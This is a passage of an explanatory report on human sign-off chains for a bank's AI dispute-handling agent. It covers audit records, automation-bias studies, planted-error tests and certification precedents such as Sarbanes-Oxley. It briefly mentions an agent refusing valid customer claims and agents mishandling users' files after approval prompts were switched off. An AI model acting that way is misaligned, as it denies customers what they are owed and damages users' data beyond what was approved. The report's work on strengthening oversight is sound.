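Auditors can test a signed statement only if the bank has kept what the statement describes. "Version 4.2" has to refer to a stored configuration, including the model snapshot, instructions, tool definitions, policy documents and the agent's memory. If the provider withdraws the model before an audit, the auditors can reread old cases but can't rerun them.

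The bank should keep all 2,000 sampled traces with the investigators' decisions. It should also keep the list of 40,000 case numbers and the seed (the starting number the software used for its random selection). An auditor can then repeat the draw and check whether anyone swapped a difficult case for an easy one. The letters contain personal information, so the bank must restrict access to them and decide when to delete them.

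A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible. For each entry, software calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits a trace from 3 November, its new hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash to hide the edit, so the bank should send the latest hash to internal audit every day to store separately. The log can still be incomplete.

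### How often people miss an agent's errors

Good records don't help if the people reading them overlook the errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote short programs with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that passed the automated checks, although the instructions included a warning that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 they didn't fix, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

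They did more than run the required check in 65 of the 71 cases, but only 35 cases produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and they misread it in five of those. One program ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them, so only a test that included a refund would show the fault. Similarly, a validator who wants to know whether the dispute agent applies the 90-day limit has to look at disputes that arrived between 90 and 120 days after the purchase, because even fifty others would not show whether it does.

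Participants found 12 of 24 defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is only suggestive. Still, an investigator reviewing an agent with a 2% error rate reads an average of 49 correct decisions between serious errors.

A clearer display may not solve this problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge a web-browsing agent's answers, half of which were wrong. The employees judged 73% correctly with the agent's ordinary trace and 77% with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, a difference too small to mean much in such a small study. They found errors faster with the new display, but they were also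 more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary trace.

In an earlier experiment in the same paper, people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that summaries of an agent's steps can create an "illusion of accountability". An executive who reads a well-organised summary of the dispute agent's controls but none of its decisions could be misled in the same way.

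Professionals also follow bad advice, though estimates of how often vary widely. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training. They could consult ChatGPT's advice on six invented cases, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians given advice with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given advice without added errors scored 84.9%.

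*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

Other studies found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure didn't change how often this happened, but it made the resulting errors larger. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9.0% of the public and 3.9% of cadets at the US Military Academy followed incorrect advice.

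Part of the gap arises because the radiology figures cover only cases with a wrong suggestion, while the 560 pathology assessments include cases with correct advice. How realistic the tasks were may also matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Evidence of bias was weaker when experts did tasks like those in their own jobs. The bank's investigators are experts doing their own jobs, so they may do better than the programmers, but the radiology result suggests that expertise doesn't fully protect against automation bias.

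More signers help only if they look at different evidence. Suppose each of three people has a 39% chance of noticing a fault, as in the programming experiment. If their chances are independent, at least one of them notices it 77% of the time (1 − 0.61³). If all three read the same summary and overlook the same things, the figure stays at 39%. The owner should therefore check the logs, the validator should read traces that the owner did not select, and the executive should read actual errors and customers' complaints.

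### Effort, pay and workload

Reviewers also need to know the rules the agent is supposed to follow. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the task's rules. At the dispute desk, an investigator would probably notice a reply with the wrong amount but could easily accept a filing based on an outdated time limit.

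Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, although the bonus was only 75 pence. When people who rejected a figure also had to supply the correct one, they rejected slightly fewer figures, both wrong and right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. If an investigator can approve a decision with one click but must fill in a long form to report an error, the bank should expect fewer error reports.

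People who must approve too many actions may stop reading them, a problem that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes as "approval fatigue". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the 105, approval was automatic, as when users had switched off the prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. (Some reports had both problems.)

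These reports suggest that the bank should ask for few signatures and make each one matter. An executive is more likely to think about one statement a quarter than about 3,000 refusals a week. It is less clear how much personal responsibility improves attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, the task and the interface, which gives some support to the idea that signing helps.

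### Blind review and planted errors

In a blind review, investigators decide a dispute from the letter and the bank's records before they see the agent's decision, so that it cannot influence their own. They then read the agent's reply to check for false or misleading statements. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* also made their own estimates before seeing the AI's advice, which may be one reason they seldom abandoned a correct judgement.

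Using only one blind reviewer is risky. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people and an LLM judge separately assessed 60 test cases. The judge's agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.44 with one person but only 0.15 with the other. A company that had asked just one of them could have badly misjudged how closely its LLM judge agrees with human reviewers.

People tend to miss rare things, and blind review doesn't solve this. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the images showed such cells, the students missed 51% of them. A majority vote among seven students did slightly worse, because most students made the same mistake.

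Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling app. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the images that participants had to label. The app mixed in images with known answers and immediately showed participants whether they had got those right. When half of the known-answer images showed cancerous cells, instead of 20%, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the images they had to label but raised more false alarms.

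The dispute agent's serious errors are much rarer, so investigators may miss many of them. The bank can find out by planting errors. Suppose it mixes 40 old cases with known serious errors into November's 2,000, and investigators find 30 of them. They are catching 75% of serious errors, so the agent's true error rate is probably closer to 2.2% ÷ 0.75, or 2.9%. The 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 60% to 86%, which puts the error rate anywhere between 2.6% and 3.7%, even before allowing for chance in the main sample. (This assumes that a second investigator confirms every reported error, so that false alarms don't inflate the count.)

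Morgan signed off on an agent that seemed to be within tolerance, but given this result, it might not be. The statement should therefore also report how many of the planted errors the investigators found.

Planting 40 errors would measure the problem but do little to fix it, because only about 4% of the cases would contain an error. To imitate the field experiment more closely, investigators could start each week with 20 known cases, half of them containing errors, and learn the right answers immediately. This might work less well for disputes than for blood cells, but the planted errors would show whether it worked.

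### Executive certification under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

American companies have had a comparable sign-off requirement for more than twenty years. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify personally that their company's financial filings are accurate, and to vouch for the internal controls that produced them. Section 906 has its own certification requirement, with criminal penalties for knowing or wilful violations, according to *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-oxley Act of 2002*, which argues for punishing recklessness too.

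The word "knowingly" gives executives an incentive to ask fewer questions, because knowing less may make them safer. The sample statement reduces this advantage by listing what Morgan read. Its open exceptions have a precedent. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here* explains that executives must state that they told the auditors and the board's audit committee about every significant deficiency in the company's controls.

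Section 404(a) also requires every listed company's management to assess those controls each year. Section 404(b) requires an independent auditor to attest to management's assessment, but Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have exempted many smaller companies.

It is hard to tell from the number of corrected accounts whether reporting improved. Treasury & Risk (2006) reported that the share of listed companies announcing such corrections (restatements) rose from 3.7% to 6.8% between July 2002 and September 2005. The accounts might have become worse, or executives and auditors might have found more of the old errors. The dispute desk could also see reported errors rise after it introduces a chain, and punishing investigators for reporting more of them would be a mistake.

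Evidence on the auditors' attestation is more favourable. In a study reported by Claims Journal (2011), SEC staff concluded that Section 404 makes financial reporting more reliable and that the cost of part (b) had fallen. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, cites the office's 2013 finding that exempt companies generally restated their accounts more often than companies subject to the attestation. But exempt companies are also smaller, which may explain some of the difference.

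Executives sign at both exempt and non-exempt companies, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the signature. The two groups differ in whether an outside auditor attests to the assessment of controls. The evidence therefore supports the validator's part of the bank's chain better than Morgan's.

The outside check is expensive. GAO found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption, and generally levelled off afterwards, though the sample of 96 companies was too small to represent all listed companies. Small companies paid less, but the costs took up a larger share of their resources. In *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens* (Ho), the head of a biotechnology company puts the company's total spending on part (b) at $11 million.

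The cost may also reduce other useful work. In testimony to Congress, Allen (2025) presented evidence that the attestation requirement may lead young companies to invest less in innovation and produce less of it. Ho reports that another witness, John Coates, replied that most companies subject to the requirement benefit from it, and that the costs in Allen's study did not outweigh the benefits. A third, Lawrence Cunningham, objected that a company can have strong controls and still misreport its finances. The dispute desk could likewise collect every signature on time while its agent refuses valid claims.

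Certification may protect senior executives. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore found that once the act was in force, companies subject to Section 404 became less likely to replace their chief executives after announcing a restatement, while similar exempt companies became more likely to. One possible explanation is that compliance reassured outsiders, so boards felt less pressure to act. Another is that better controls made restatements a weaker sign of misconduct. At the bank, a head of disputes who had ignored complaints about the agent might similarly point to the validator's signature as a defence.

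### New York's cybersecurity certification

New York's Part 500 is a cybersecurity regulation for banks, insurers and other companies licensed by the state's Department of Financial Services. Each April, a company has to certify that it materially complied during the previous year, or acknowledge that it didn't and identify the gaps. Its highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer both sign, and the company keeps the supporting records for five years.

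The option to acknowledge a failure is worth copying, because an executive who can only sign or miss the deadline is under pressure to sign. The sign-off statement for the dispute agent could offer three choices: continue, continue with restrictions, or stop.

The regulator has checked whether certificates are true. In 2021, National Securities Corporation agreed to pay $3 million in a case that included a false certification for 2019, when it had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The certificate gave the regulator a specific claim to check against the company's systems.

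It is harder to say whether certification has made companies more secure. Part 500 also requires technical safeguards, and both attacks and defences have changed since it took effect, so the number of breaches doesn't measure the effect of the signatures. Their cost is also hard to separate, because a company would need to pay for most of the safeguards anyway.

### Outside auditors for AI companies

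Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would set up its own team and appoint an outside auditor to check the safety of its models, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story of 4 December 2026 in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 January 2027, they also committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls and will aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance.

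The agreement is part of a nonbinding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes the news outlet Semafor. The deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the deadline for the standards, so some auditors may start work without agreed criteria. Auditors of company accounts, by contrast, follow established standards, and a public oversight board inspects their work.

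Even a thorough audit of a provider would not replace the bank's chain. The audit might show whether the provider controls its models properly, but the auditor would have no reason to know that the dispute agent was reading an old policy document. If the provider published the findings, the validator could use them as one piece of evidence.

### Delay

Requiring several signatures for every change can slow down urgent decisions. The bank can avoid the worst delays by requiring signatures only to continue or expand the agent's use, never to restrict it. The manager on duty can then immediately stop the agent from closing cases, and Morgan's signature is needed only to lift the restriction.

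Improvements still have to wait for sign-off. If a new model would cut the serious-error rate from 2% to 1%, each week of waiting means 100 more customers with serious errors. Deputies and tests approved in advance can shorten the wait, but no design can remove it, because the validator needs time to check whether the new model is better.

### Cost

The sign-off chain should add little work if the bank already reads a weekly sample. Suppose that every quarter the validator rereads 100 cases at 15 minutes each, the owner spends two days gathering evidence, and Morgan and the auditors spend 14 hours between them. The total is about 55 hours. Investigators who read 500 cases a week at the same speed spend about 1,600 hours a quarter, so sign-off adds about 3% to that time.

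Most of the effort in human sign-off goes into reading the agent's work, and the agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much people need to read. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 10,000 cases a week, that would be a difference of 960 reviews.

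The bank can save money by using a full chain only for agents that can seriously harm customers, and a single signature for one that drafts internal summaries. This doesn't help a small bank whose only powerful agent needs the full chain. It could hire an outside validator for a few days, but it would still pay more per case than a large bank.

### Blame without power

A signature can make someone responsible for a system they don't control. Dissanayake and colleagues argue that leaving final approval to a user doesn't establish meaningful responsibility, because the user may not understand the work well enough to judge it. If an investigator had to read 50 cases and then sign that the dispute agent was safe, the signature would give the bank someone to blame but no better evidence that the agent was safe.

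Each person should therefore sign only for what they examined and can influence. Investigators sign for their own decisions on cases, while Morgan, who can stop the agent, signs for its continued use. The validator should report to someone other than the head of disputes. The bank should record every refusal to sign and the reasons for it, so that an executive who overrules the validator must do so in writing.

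Sign-off works less well for faults at the provider. Nobody at the bank can confirm that the provider didn't change its servers last week, so the owner should list a possible change as an open exception rather than sign for it. The bank is still responsible to its customers.

### Rubber-stamping

Signers may approve whatever they receive, and an unbroken record of approvals can't show whether they do. Eight quarterly statements without an objection could mean the agent is performing well or that nobody reads the evidence.

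Internal audit could test this once a year, with the approval of the board's audit committee, by giving the validator documents with a deliberate flaw, such as an error rate calculated only from cases that the LLM judge had passed. If the validator signs, the bank learns that this part of the chain isn't working. The auditors should reveal the test before anyone relies on the signed statement.

Such tests catch only the kinds of carelessness the auditors think of, and signers may become more careful for a while after each one. They also don't help an attentive executive who doesn't know the time limit has changed.
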